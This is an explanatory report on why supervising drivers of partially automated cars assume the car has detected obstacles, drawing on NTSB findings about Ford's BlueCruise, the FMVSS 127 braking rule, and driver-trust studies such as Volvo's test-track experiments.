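# Whether the car has seen the obstacle: what supervising drivers assume, and how feedback, training and checks could correct it

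## What is a supervising driver asked to do, and how can the car miss an obstacle?

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. That person is still the driver. If a vehicle has stopped in the lane ahead and the car does not slow down, the driver has to notice and brake or steer around the stopped vehicle.

Engineers classify such cars on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At Level 0 the driver does all the steering and speed control, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency. Level 1 automates either steering or speed, and Level 2, also called partial automation, automates both. At Level 3 the car also monitors the road under limited conditions, and the person must take over on request. A Level 4 car does not need a person to take over within the conditions its makers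 designed it for, and a Level 5 car does not need one under any conditions. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is the important one for missed obstacles, because up to Level 2 the driver is responsible for detecting hazards.

The driver of a Level 2 car must monitor the surroundings, detect hazards, detect failures of the automation, and stay ready to take control, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The report also quotes the SAE standard, which describes Level 2 as "capable of only limited" detection of and response to objects and events, so a car can miss an obstacle and still meet the definition of Level 2. These cars are common. The NTSB cites a study of 2023 models from nine large manufacturers, not including Tesla, in which 54% of the cars had automatic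 lane centering, which comes with automatic speed control.

Unlike an ordinary driver, a supervising driver who sees a stopped vehicle must judge whether the car will avoid hitting it, and must do so early enough to act if it won't.

The supervisor may be an owner or a test operator. An owner learns how the car behaves mostly by using it, but also from the manual and perhaps a dealer's demonstration. A test operator is an employee who sits in a vehicle under development and intervenes when the automation fails. The developer may intend the vehicle for Level 4, with nobody at the wheel, but during testing the operator watches it much as an owner watches a Level 2 car. An employer can train operators, give them procedures and review their drives, which nobody does for an owner. But operators supervise software that engineers are still changing, so what they learned about last month's version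 may not hold for this one.

### Failures without a warning

When the car approaches a limit that its own checks can recognize, it may issue a take-over request, a signal for the driver to resume control. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this planned handover with a silent failure, in which the driver gets no explicit alert. According to the paper, a silent failure can occur when the system malfunctions, reaches a limit that its self-monitoring does not cover, or misclassifies or fails to classify an object.

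In their own experiment, they added a constant error to the car's rate of turn on a simulated bend, so that the car drifted toward the edge of the road. Drivers got no alert and had to notice the drift and take over. They reacted more slowly when the drift was milder. A missed obstacle gives the driver fewer signs of a problem than a drift does, because the car holds its lane and speed exactly as it would on an empty road.

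It is hard to make a car warn its driver about an object it has not detected, because the car would need some indication that the object is there, and the failure is that it has none.

### From sensor signal to brakes

The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is a useful example because the NTSB obtained design details and recorded data from Ford after two fatal collisions with stopped vehicles. Both Mach-Es ran version 1.0 of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which is the version described here. The car has a mid-range radar and two short-range radars behind the front bumper, two more short-range radars at the rear, and a forward-facing camera at the top of the windshield. The system processes the signals from these sensors in several steps before it applies the brakes, and it can miss or discard an obstacle at any of them.

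To detect an obstacle, the car's sensors need a usable signal from it. A camera needs light and contrast, and Ford warns in its owner's manual of limited detection of "vehicles at night without tail lights." A van ahead may also hide the obstacle. In what testers call a cut-out scenario, the van changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle, which the sensors can detect only in the last few seconds before the car reaches it.

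Next, software has to pick the obstacle out of the background, which is difficult with radar when the obstacle is stationary. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but overpasses, signs and bridge abutments also return echoes, and a moving car approaches them at the same speed as it would a stopped vehicle. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may therefore delay or even withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when radar is the only evidence of it.

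After the car detects an object, its software has to classify what the object is and whether it is moving. Ford's cruise control defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never interpreted as moving. A car that had already stopped when it came into view therefore counts as stationary, but one that brakes to a halt in view of the sensors does not, even though the two look the same through the windshield. Even if an owner's car has stopped smoothly behind slowing traffic many times, that experience doesn't show how it will respond to a vehicle that was stopped all along.

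The software must then predict whether and when the paths will meet. Time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. If a car is traveling at 72 mph and an object 70 meters ahead is standing still, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds. If the object is moving away at 50 mph, the time is about 7 seconds. Software that mistakes a stopped object for a moving one can therefore treat an emergency as routine traffic. Errors about position matter too. A highway lane is commonly 12 feet wide, so at 400 feet an angular error of less than one degree is enough to shift an object from the middle of the lane to its edge. Ford told the NTSB that long range brings "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection."

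Even when a car locates and labels an object correctly, it does not brake automatically until the evidence passes a threshold. The Mach-E combines camera and radar data, a process called fusion, and assigns each detected vehicle a confidence level from 0 to 5. Emergency braking requires level 5. In one of the two fatal crashes, the fusion system registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, at confidence 0, and the Mach-E never requested braking.

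Finally, the car needs enough distance to stop. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 62 mph and braking at 1 g, about the limit on a dry road, must start braking at least 146 feet from the obstacle. Steering or pressing the accelerator may also override emergency braking.

A "missed object" can therefore be either an obstacle that the car never detected or one that it detected but did not treat as something to avoid. The two look the same from the driver's seat. The difference matters for informing the driver, because a screen that marks detected objects would omit the first kind and might well show the second, even though the car would not brake for it.

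### Cruise control, warning and emergency braking

In the Mach-E, different functions can respond to a vehicle ahead, and they follow different rules. BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking run alongside it.

| | Adaptive cruise control | Forward collision warning | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead | Alerts the driver with a display and a chime | Brakes when the driver has not, or adds force to weak braking |
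| Evidence needed | Sensors must identify the object as a hazard | No fixed confidence level; radar alone can suffice for moving objects | Camera and radar combined, at confidence 5 of 5 |
| Stationary vehicles | No slowing above 65 mph, by design | Above 3 mph, up to the car's top speed, according to the manual | Above 3 mph, up to the car's top speed, according to the manual |
| Driver's control | Driver switches it on | Always on | Driver can disable it until the next start |

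Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected the vehicle. Below 65 mph it may slow, provided the sensors have identified the object as a hazard. Yet Ford allows drivers to use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph on highways it has mapped, and with their hands on the wheel at up to 113 mph. At 70 mph, the car can therefore steer itself and follow moving traffic, but its cruise control will not respond to a vehicle that was already stopped in the lane.

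The conditions that led Ford to restrict the cruise control also weaken the remaining safeguards, the warning and the emergency braking. Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of camera-and-radar emergency braking to reach sufficient confidence to activate at high speed in darkness, with a stationary vehicle ahead and other vehicles maneuvering nearby.

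The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit. In it, Ford states that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system." The pages on collision warning and emergency braking give an operating range up to the car's maximum speed, for both stationary and moving vehicles, and caution that darkness can degrade performance. The NTSB calls this information "somewhat conflicting."

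The omission matters to a driver who shares control of the speed with the car, because that driver needs some expectation of when it will slow down. Ford also tells owners to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but that instruction does not tell them when the car will slow down. A driver who followed it and braked for every stopped vehicle without waiting for the car would not need the number 65. The NTSB doubts that more knowledge would be enough. It argues that expecting drivers to understand the limits of emergency braking, while also weighing the risks of speeding, "is not an effective safety strategy."

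### Why a manufacturer accepts misses

Ford said the 65 mph rule was meant to avoid false alarms. If the software mistakes a sign or an overpass for a stopped vehicle, the car brakes unnecessarily, which endangers the traffic behind it at highway speed.

Even if a car rarely brakes for harmless objects, most of its braking can be unjustified, as an invented example shows. Suppose a car passes 10,000 harmless roadside objects for every stopped vehicle it meets in its lane, and that it always brakes for the stopped vehicle but also brakes for 0.1% of the harmless objects. The driver then gets ten false brakings for each real hazard. In general, if the car brakes for every hazard, the share of brakings that are justified is 1 / (1 + *N* × *f*), where *N* is the number of harmless objects per hazard and *f* is the false-braking rate. In this example, the share is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

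The engineers can raise the threshold. In this example, the stricter setting, whose figures are also invented, cuts the false-braking rate to 0.001% but catches only six in ten stopped vehicles. In the time it takes to meet ten real hazards, the car now brakes correctly six times, misses four hazards and brakes falsely once. Most drivers would much prefer this car, and on nearly every trip it would be better. They wouldn't notice that it misses hazards until it failed to brake for one.

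Truck drivers complain of false braking. In Land Line's *NHTSA*, a news report from a trucking magazine, they describe emergency braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. The report also covers a federal investigation, opened in 2023, into 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a travel lane with nothing in front of them.

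The trade-off also explains why each function has its own threshold. An unnecessary chime annoys the driver, whereas unnecessary emergency braking can cause a collision, so a manufacturer can set the warning to trigger on weaker evidence. Cruise control has a different difficulty because it is supposed to brake gently, which takes more distance. On the NTSB's braking assumptions, an emergency stop takes about 80 feet from 45 mph and 210 feet from 75 mph. At an assumed 0.3 g, a gentle stop from 75 mph takes more than 600 feet, but the BlueCruise module logs a vehicle ahead only within 492 feet. To stop comfortably from that speed, the software would have to start braking at a distance where its evidence is weakest.

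This is a reasonable argument for caution at high speed, but a weaker one for a fixed cutoff. A fixed cutoff rules out even mild slowing for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have identified well, and it leaves the driver as the main defense at the speeds where there is least time to react.

### What newer cars and the US standard change

Safety tests did not reveal any of this because they were run at speeds that were too low. When Ford built these cars, the US government's New Car Assessment Program tested emergency braking against a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph and collision warning at up to 45 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also tested at up to 25 mph, and the European program Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph. The 2022 Mach-E performed well in all of these tests.

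Testers have since raised their speeds, with the Insurance Institute going to 43 mph in April 2025. Euro NCAP began assessing cruise control itself in 2024, and its protocol of October 2025 has cars approach a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph. The protocol shows what testers want to measure, but not whether cars on sale can handle it. According to the NTSB, no US rating program assesses cruise control in this way. Shepardson (2025) reported that the US government had also delayed its own updated test program, with revised emergency-braking criteria, from model year 2026 to 2027.

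The larger change is a federal standard, FMVSS 127. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds to have emergency braking that reacts to both vehicles and pedestrians. At speeds up to 62 mph, the system must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, whether moving or stationary, including at night on low beams. Between 62 and 90 mph, it only has to activate before impact, and the rule sets no minimum reduction in speed.

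Emergency braking that activates but doesn't prevent a crash could still make the crash much less harmful. In an NTSB example, a car traveling at 74 mph starts emergency braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. Citing a study of US crash data, the NTSB puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at roughly 76% for an impact at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. But a manufacturer could meet the performance requirements with a system that brakes much later, and the NTSB calls the benefit above 62 mph speculative. The requirements also cover only warning and emergency braking, so a car could meet them even if its cruise control never slows for stationary vehicles on the highway and emergency braking starts at the last moment.

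Carmakers must comply by September 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 for major manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. This is only a proposed rule, though some headlines announced an extension. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins from before the proposal, points out that the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts a change.

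In proposing the delay, NHTSA cited preliminary tests of model-year 2025 vehicles in which emergency braking struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Those are two of the conditions Ford had named to the NTSB. Safety advocates quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) call the delay unnecessary and find it odd that the same department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The two sides disagree more about the deadline than about how well the equipment works now, and a driver has little reason to assume that a 2025 model will stop for a stationary vehicle on a dark highway.

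FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the proposal would also add procedures to verify that emergency braking can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver. That would help when a sensor breaks, but the driver would get no alert when every sensor works and the software mistakes a stopped car for part of the roadside, because the system would have no malfunction to detect.

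## Why do supervisors come to expect the car to see obstacles?

Most supervisors learn what a partially automated car can do by watching it drive. The car slows behind a truck, follows a bend and stops in a queue, and each success gives the driver a little more reason to let it handle the next situation. People usually learn about machines this way without trouble, but it is a poor way to learn which obstacles the car will miss, because the car seldom misses one and those it misses can look just like the ones it brakes for.

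For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers. The drivers had used Autopilot, Tesla's highway system, for about 27 months on average, and 22 of them described relying on it too much. Some relied on it when they were distracted or the weather was bad, and some trusted it because it had worked well over time.

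Most of these drivers also had FSD Beta, an unfinished Level 2 system that worked on city streets as well as highways. The researchers counted nobody who overrelied on it. 25 people said it added to their workload and 19 said it added to their stress, because they had to be ready for a mistake at any moment. Drivers seem to stay alert when the car errs often, but not when it errs rarely. Other factors could also explain the difference, though. The drivers had had FSD Beta for only about eight months, Tesla had given many of them early access because of their high safety scores, and it had warned them by email that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time." Nordhoff and colleagues also recruited through Tesla forums and social media, so their counts don't show how common overreliance is among owners in general.

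### How little a clean record shows

A long run of successes is weak evidence about rare failures, as an invented example shows. Suppose the car handles every obstacle except for 1 in 500 that is of a kind it always fails to handle, such as a vehicle on a fast road that had already stopped before it came into view. If encounters are independent, a driver who meets 300 obstacles has a chance of 0.998 to the power 300, or about 55%, of never meeting that kind. More than half of such drivers would therefore see a perfect record, because their car was never tested on the obstacles it cannot handle.

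Three hundred successes are only slight evidence that a car has no such weakness. A car without it would have a clean record every time, and the car in the example would have one 55% of the time, so a clean record is only 1.8 times as likely with the better car. A driver who started out thinking the two equally likely should now be about 65% confident that the car has no such weakness. Most people would feel much surer than that after 300 successes.

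A driver would need about 1,500 encounters to have a 95% chance of meeting the difficult kind at least once. Even 300 successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 100.

Drivers learn less from real driving than in the example, because encounters are not independent. A commuter who drives the same road at the same hour every day meets much the same obstacles, and could drive for years without seeing how the car responds to a stopped vehicle at 75 mph in the dark. A test operator covers more miles and may reach 1,500 encounters within weeks, but rarely all with the same version of the software.

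Drivers also can't judge the car's performance in many encounters. If a driver brakes early for a stopped van, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked. If the car passes a van parked on the shoulder, it may have detected the van and rightly ignored it, or it may not have detected it at all. A driver who counts both encounters as successes credits the car with more successes than the evidence supports.

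### From obstacles the car has handled to obstacles it hasn't met

The figure of 300 in the example is based on the assumption that every obstacle tests the same ability. Drivers naturally assume this too, because when a car brakes for a slowing truck, it appears from the driver's seat to have seen a truck. But software may distinguish between obstacles by properties the driver cannot observe, as Ford's cruise control does with vehicles that had stopped before they came into view. A driver who doesn't notice the distinction counts the car's successes with one kind of obstacle as evidence about the other kind.

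Drivers similarly infer good detection from good driving. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of people who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving, quotes a driver who could barely see through the windshield during a storm, "but the car saw everything and drove perfectly." The driver could tell that the car stayed on the road, but not that it saw everything. If there was nothing in the lane to hit, a car with poor obstacle detection could have driven just as well. The same person reported driving about one mile by hand on a 600-mile trip.

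People also judge a car's ability by how little it asks of them. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, combined the results of four studies:

- an online survey of about 2,100 drivers in Germany, Spain, China and the United States;
- seven months of driving data from 132 vehicles in Gothenburg, followed by interviews with 12 drivers;
- a road study near San Francisco with 20 first-time users;
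- a road study in Gothenburg with 16 first-time users.

In the two road studies, a person secretly played the part of the automation so that participants could try a Level 2 mode and a more automated one in the same vehicle. In both studies, the less participants had to do, the more capable they thought the car was.

That guess is reasonable but can mislead. The Mach-E allows hands-free driving at speeds where its cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles, so a driver who takes hands-free mode as a sign that the car will deal with obstacles will be wrong about stationary vehicles at those speeds.

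Novakazi also found that people start with expectations taken from the media, friends, the law and earlier cars, and use them to interpret what the car does. News coverage and an unsettled legal status made some participants wary, so these expectations don't always inflate trust. Once formed, a belief about the car's performance can outweigh what the car displays. In the Gothenburg interviews, messages about the automation's status sometimes misled drivers whose own impression of how well it was working conflicted with the messages. The analysis rests largely on what people said and on observation of novices, so it is good evidence of how drivers reason about a car's abilities, but not of how late they would brake for an obstacle the car had missed.

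### Names and first descriptions

Some of an owner's expectations before the first drive come from the manufacturer. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* points out that drivers had to monitor FSD Beta constantly despite the name "Full Self-Driving." It also cites a survey by Teoh, in which people were more likely to think it safe to do other things at the wheel when the system was called "Autopilot" than when it had one of the other names in the survey.

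*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested what happens once people drive, which a survey about names can't show. The study, done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 car. All of them were given the same one, a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, and its badges were covered. Half were told the system was called "DriveAssist," in materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half were told it was called "AutonoDrive," in materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. Both sets contained the same safety facts. Within each half, some people read a booklet, some watched a video and some had a researcher demonstrate the system on the road. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling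 driver with hands behind the head, while the DriveAssist booklet showed the driver's hands on the lap, near the wheel.

After this introduction, 88 of the 90 correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. The researchers also described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking toward the lane or a car in the next lane moving across, and asked whether the system would avoid each one without help. In all eight cases, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the other group that it would. Super Cruise is not a collision avoidance system, however, and probably would not have done enough in most of these cases.

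So drivers can know their duty and still misjudge when they will need to act on it. Telling them to stay attentive does not correct this misjudgment, because drivers who already accept that instruction still make the error.

Then everyone drove about 31 miles on a quiet highway in dry daylight and answered the questions again. The groups' answers about collisions moved closer together, as Singer and Jenness had expected, and only three of the eight differences were still significant. The AutonoDrive group had not become more realistic, since its answers had not changed significantly, but the DriveAssist group had become more confident about five of the eight collisions. The share of the DriveAssist group who thought the car would definitely or probably slow for a tight curve if the driver had set the speed too high also rose, from 27% to 62%. Very little on the drive could have tested these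 beliefs. Singer and Jenness suggest that drivers formed a generally good impression of the car and extended it to situations they had not met.

Experience can correct a false belief when it includes the relevant failure. Singer and Jenness contrast their result with a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, who gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or wrong descriptions of adaptive cruise control. Over three drives in six weeks, the groups' beliefs converged on the correct description. In a later road study, Beggiato and colleagues followed 15 new users through ten drives on the same route. Trust settled after the fifth drive, about three and a half hours in, and the drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never met. This is discouraging for rare kinds of missed object, because a driver told about one on the first day may go years without a reminder.

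The AAA Foundation experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the name, because the wording, the pictures and the researcher's manner changed along with it. When asked, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness say a name might influence even people who recognize that it exaggerates. Their group averages can't confirm this, because the drivers who recognized the exaggeration may not be the ones who overestimated the car.

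### The thought that one can always take over

Some drivers notice that the car makes mistakes and still feel safe. For *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) went back to 99 of the interviews with Tesla users. They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned braking, accelerating or lane control close to words about safety or trust, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. In 28 of the passages about braking and safety, the car had not done so. The drivers felt unsafe in 21 of these and safe in seven. One of those who felt safe kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, to override sudden braking. Another braked manually when the car was slow to respond to a stop sign, and had "never felt unsafe." These figures count passages rather than people, and the keyword search will have missed drivers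 who expressed the same thought in other words.

These drivers are right to be ready to override the car, and one who brakes before a stop sign has done the job properly. A stop sign is an easy test, though, because drivers can see it from far away, know where the car should start slowing, and have seconds to spare after deciding that it won't. Correcting fifty errors like this is good evidence that a driver can correct errors that leave plenty of time. But when a van changes lane and reveals a stopped car, drivers may have only three seconds to see it, wait for their own car to respond, give up waiting and steer.

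Easy takeovers also give drivers less reason to lose trust in the car after a mistake, because they can correct it with a tap on the brake. They may assume that braking late is the car's driving style when the car has not detected anything. One driver interviewed described tapping the brake whenever the car's behavior seemed unsafe or even uncertain, and growing more comfortable as they drove more.

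### Why an expectation delays the response

A belief that the car will brake is harmful only if drivers still hold it after the car fails to slow. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses predictive processing to explain why drivers may drop the belief too late. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When the input differs from the prediction, a person either acts to remove the difference or revises the prediction.

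For a driver closing in on an obstacle, the important signal is looming, the growth of the obstacle's image in the visual field. An object of width *W* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *W*/*d*, and if the car approaches at speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of *Wv*/*d*². When a driver approaches a stopped car 1.8 meters wide at 70 km/h (43 mph), its image grows by about 0.6 degrees per second at 60 meters, with 3.1 seconds left, and by about 2.2 degrees per second at 30 meters, with 1.5 seconds left. So a driver who tolerates four times as much looming before acting has half as much time left to act.

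When people drive by hand, they know that an obstacle's image will keep growing unless they brake, and they act while it is still growing slowly. A driver who expects the car to brake predicts that the image will grow at first, then level off as the car slows. The early growth doesn't surprise that driver, because a successful automatic stop would begin the same way. The prediction fails only when the growth doesn't level off, and by then the image is growing fast.

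Pipkorn and colleagues take this idea from a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which a vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning. Drivers using adaptive cruise control braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to slow down for them. This comparison supports the idea well because the two groups differed in what their equipment normally did.

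Their own evidence comes from a test track near Gothenburg, where 76 drivers supervised a Volvo that drove reliably for half an hour before a stationary object appeared in the lane. All 21 drivers who hit the object were among the 46 who afterward reported high trust that the car would handle it. High-trust drivers also generally steered later, as the account predicts.

But 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. If they too expected the car to act, they should have tolerated more looming before steering, yet they steered at about the same time as the low-trust drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The drivers who avoided the object may have noticed it sooner or reacted faster. They may have kept predicting the motion of the vehicle ahead from moment to moment, while the drivers who crashed followed the traffic only in general terms and had to start predicting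 it when the object appeared. Or the drivers who crashed may have built up evidence from looming more slowly, whatever they expected the car to do.

High-trust drivers who avoided the object showed the first signs of surprise earlier than those who hit it, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The researchers did not measure what drivers were predicting before the object appeared. They asked about trust only after the event, when each driver knew how it had ended, and they describe the link between trust and crashing as an association. With so many possible additions, predictive processing can fit almost any individual driver's behaviour after the fact. It explains why expecting the car to brake should delay people on average, but it does not yet predict which trusting drivers will react late. To find out, researchers would have to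 change drivers' expectations deliberately and record how much looming each driver accepts.

### What drivers say they trust and what they do

Questionnaires can be misleading about how a supervisor will act. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 university students simulated videos of an automated car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck. Each session began with ten videos, in which the car always succeeded for half the students and always failed for the other half. In the next twenty, it failed once, four times or six times (95%, 80% or 70% accuracy). Every student saw all three accuracy levels, in sessions two days apart.

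The students rated their trust after each of the twenty videos. Nobody had told them how accurate the car was, but their ratings followed its accuracy closely. Trust fell after a failure and recovered after the next success. The first ten videos made no significant difference to the overall ratings.

The researchers also paused each video before the outcome and asked students whether they would like to take over, then asked afterward whether they wanted to change their answer. These answers varied with the opening videos but not significantly with accuracy. Students who had begun with ten successes changed their answers less often, and their first answers more often matched what the car then did.

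Ayoub and colleagues call this second measure behavioral, but answering a question about a paused video is very different from grabbing a steering wheel. A student could also earn a high matching score by predicting failures correctly, and an observant student had a clue because all the failures happened in bad weather. The result is weak evidence that early successes can influence decisions after people's stated trust has adjusted.

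The finding about stated trust is firmer, although it applies to failures that people see often. The students saw even the best car in the experiment fail in 1 video out of 20. At the rate of 1 in 500 from the invented example, a student would have to watch an average of 25 sets of 20 videos to see one failure.

Singer and Jenness recorded what people did in a moving car, and again beliefs and behavior did not always match. They did match when the AutonoDrive group, which believed the car could do more, kept both hands off the wheel for 88% of the sampled time, compared with 77% in the DriveAssist group, and both feet away from the pedals for 70%, compared with 54%. But people who had learned from a demonstration on the road kept their feet away from the pedals for 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had read the booklet and 49% for those who had watched the video, although all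 three groups had much the same beliefs.

Near the end of the outward leg, the car handed back control without advance notice, with a beep and a flashing red light on the steering wheel. About a fifth of the drivers took more than four seconds to take the wheel. Those who had seen a demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds. The difference between AutonoDrive and DriveAssist was not significant. The times are rough because a researcher in the passenger seat sometimes told slow drivers to take the wheel, and others may have been waiting to be told. The drivers were also responding to an alarm, which they would not get when approaching an object the car had missed.

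General questions about trust or responsibility are therefore a poor way to find out what a supervisor expects the car to do, since nearly everyone in the AAA Foundation experiment described the driver's role correctly. An employer would learn more by showing a test operator a stopped van, giving the car's speed and its distance from the van, and asking whether the car will brake and when the operator would stop waiting for it to do so.

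## Do drivers who see an obstacle still wait for the car to act?

A driver who hits a stopped vehicle may have been looking away, or may have been looking at it and waiting for the car to brake. To distinguish these cases, researchers need an obstacle that the car doesn't respond to and a recording of the driver's eyes. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments at Volvo Cars in which 106 employees supervised a car on a test track near Gothenburg. None of them worked on automated driving or as a test driver. In 76 of the drives, the car didn't respond to the obstacle, and Pipkorn and colleagues later used video of those drives to time each driver's reactions.

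### Half an hour behind a lead car

Each driver sat in a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another XC90, driven by a robot, along a rural road at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). There was no other traffic. Two researchers rode along, one as a backup driver. Apart from a deliberate drift in one experiment, the car kept its lane and its distance almost faultlessly.

After 30 minutes the cars came over a crest and through a curve, and the driver could see an object in the lane about 206 meters ahead, or 11 seconds away. The lead car soon hid it again. About 3.5 seconds before the driver would reach the object, the lead car began to swerve around it, and a second later the driver could see it fully. The object was an inflatable dummy car for some drivers and a filled garbage bag for others.

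The driver had enough time to stop. By the NTSB's figure, an emergency stop from 45 mph takes about 80 feet, so a driver who braked hard within roughly 1.3 seconds of seeing the whole object would not have hit it. The oncoming lane was also empty, so the driver could have steered around the object as the lead car had done.

The drivers had received very different amounts of preparation. Thirty got only brief instructions. The researchers told them that the car was "capable of driving itself during the whole drive" but that they should supervise it, with their hands off the wheel. They got no reminders to watch the road. All thirty looked away for more than two seconds at least once, eleven looked away for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the dummy car appeared. For this group, the XC90 did brake two seconds before it would have reached the dummy, and only one driver had started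 to steer by then.

The other 29 drivers would not necessarily have crashed. In the later experiments, even drivers who distrusted the car typically steered with about 1.9 seconds left, so automatic braking at two seconds gave most people no chance to show what they would have done. Fourteen of the thirty said they had intervened or felt an impulse to.

Another 16 drivers read in a two-page manual that the car's sensors were limited and that they had to supervise continuously, "as you would in normal driving." If they looked away for 3.4 seconds, or for most of a 12-second period, they got a message to look ahead. If they ignored it, a red icon appeared and the car slowed gently. None of these drivers looked away for more than eight seconds. The reminders were probably much of the reason, although the instructions had changed too.

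The remaining 60 drivers attended a half-hour class, most between a day and two weeks before the drive. The instructors told them that the car did not detect objects on the road, and explained a scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer around an obstacle the car has missed. These drivers also got attention reminders. Half had to keep their hands on the wheel, and a message appeared if they let go for more than five seconds. The briefing closely described the event they would face, and a company might reasonably use a similar one to prepare test operators.

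For the 76 drivers who had read the manual or attended the class, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of them hit the object.

| Preparation | Object | Collisions, hands free | Collisions, hands on wheel required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 | Not tested |
| Half-hour class | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Half-hour class | Dummy car | 3 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
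| All drivers | Both | 12 of 46 | 9 of 30 |

The overall rate is 28%, but with this many drivers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The groups are too small to show whether the class worked somewhat better than the manual. The experiments also cannot show how many collisions the instructions prevented, because every driver who approached an object that the car would ignore had been told about the car's limits. They do show that drivers can still hit an object on the road within two weeks of being told that the car does not detect such objects.

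### Noticing early and steering late

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road in the last two seconds before reaching the object. None of the 21 who hit the object braked. About half of them never steered, and about a third never touched the wheel.

Gustavsson and colleagues analyzed the drivers' accounts in 2018 and found, according to Pipkorn and colleagues, that 95% of those who crashed had expected the automation to act. One driver said they were about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag." Another trusted the car because it had made no errors so far, which is the inference from a clean record described earlier, though this record was only half an hour long.

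The video also shows when the delay arose. A driver's first sign of surprise might be a fixed gaze, a change of expression or a shift in the seat. After the event, drivers rated on a scale of 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, and Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 46 with high ratings with the 26 with low ones. (Four were in between.) The median times before reaching the object were as follows:

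| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Hands to the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Start of steering | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Trusting drivers showed surprise as early as the others but started to steer 0.8 seconds later, during which a car at 43 mph covers about 16 meters. If they had been slower to notice the object, their surprise should have come later as well.

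Drivers who met the dummy car showed surprise about two seconds earlier than those who met the bag, presumably because the dummy was bigger, but they did not steer significantly earlier. In the class-trained groups, eight of 30 drivers hit the dummy and eight of 30 hit the bag. Noticing the object earlier therefore does not seem to have helped. One reason may be that there was nothing to steer around until the lead car moved, so the timing of everyone's steering depended on that moment. Drivers who saw the object early could still have slowed down or taken hold of the wheel, but only six of the 76 braked at all.

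The collisions with the dummy car are better evidence than those with the garbage bag that people delay when they mean to avoid an obstacle. Of the 30 drivers who met the dummy, 29 steered, so at least seven of the eight who hit it tried to avoid it but started too late. Five of the 30 who met the bag never steered. A driver may well decide that a garbage bag is not worth swerving for, and some of those who crashed in the second experiment said that hitting the target in a controlled test was probably not dangerous.

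### Did trust cause the collisions?

All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, which would happen less than once in 100,000 such experiments if crashing were unrelated to the ratings. But drivers gave the ratings after the event, so the ratings may partly reflect what happened. A driver who has just hit a dummy car can most easily explain doing nothing by reporting high trust, and one who has just swerved has reason to report low trust.

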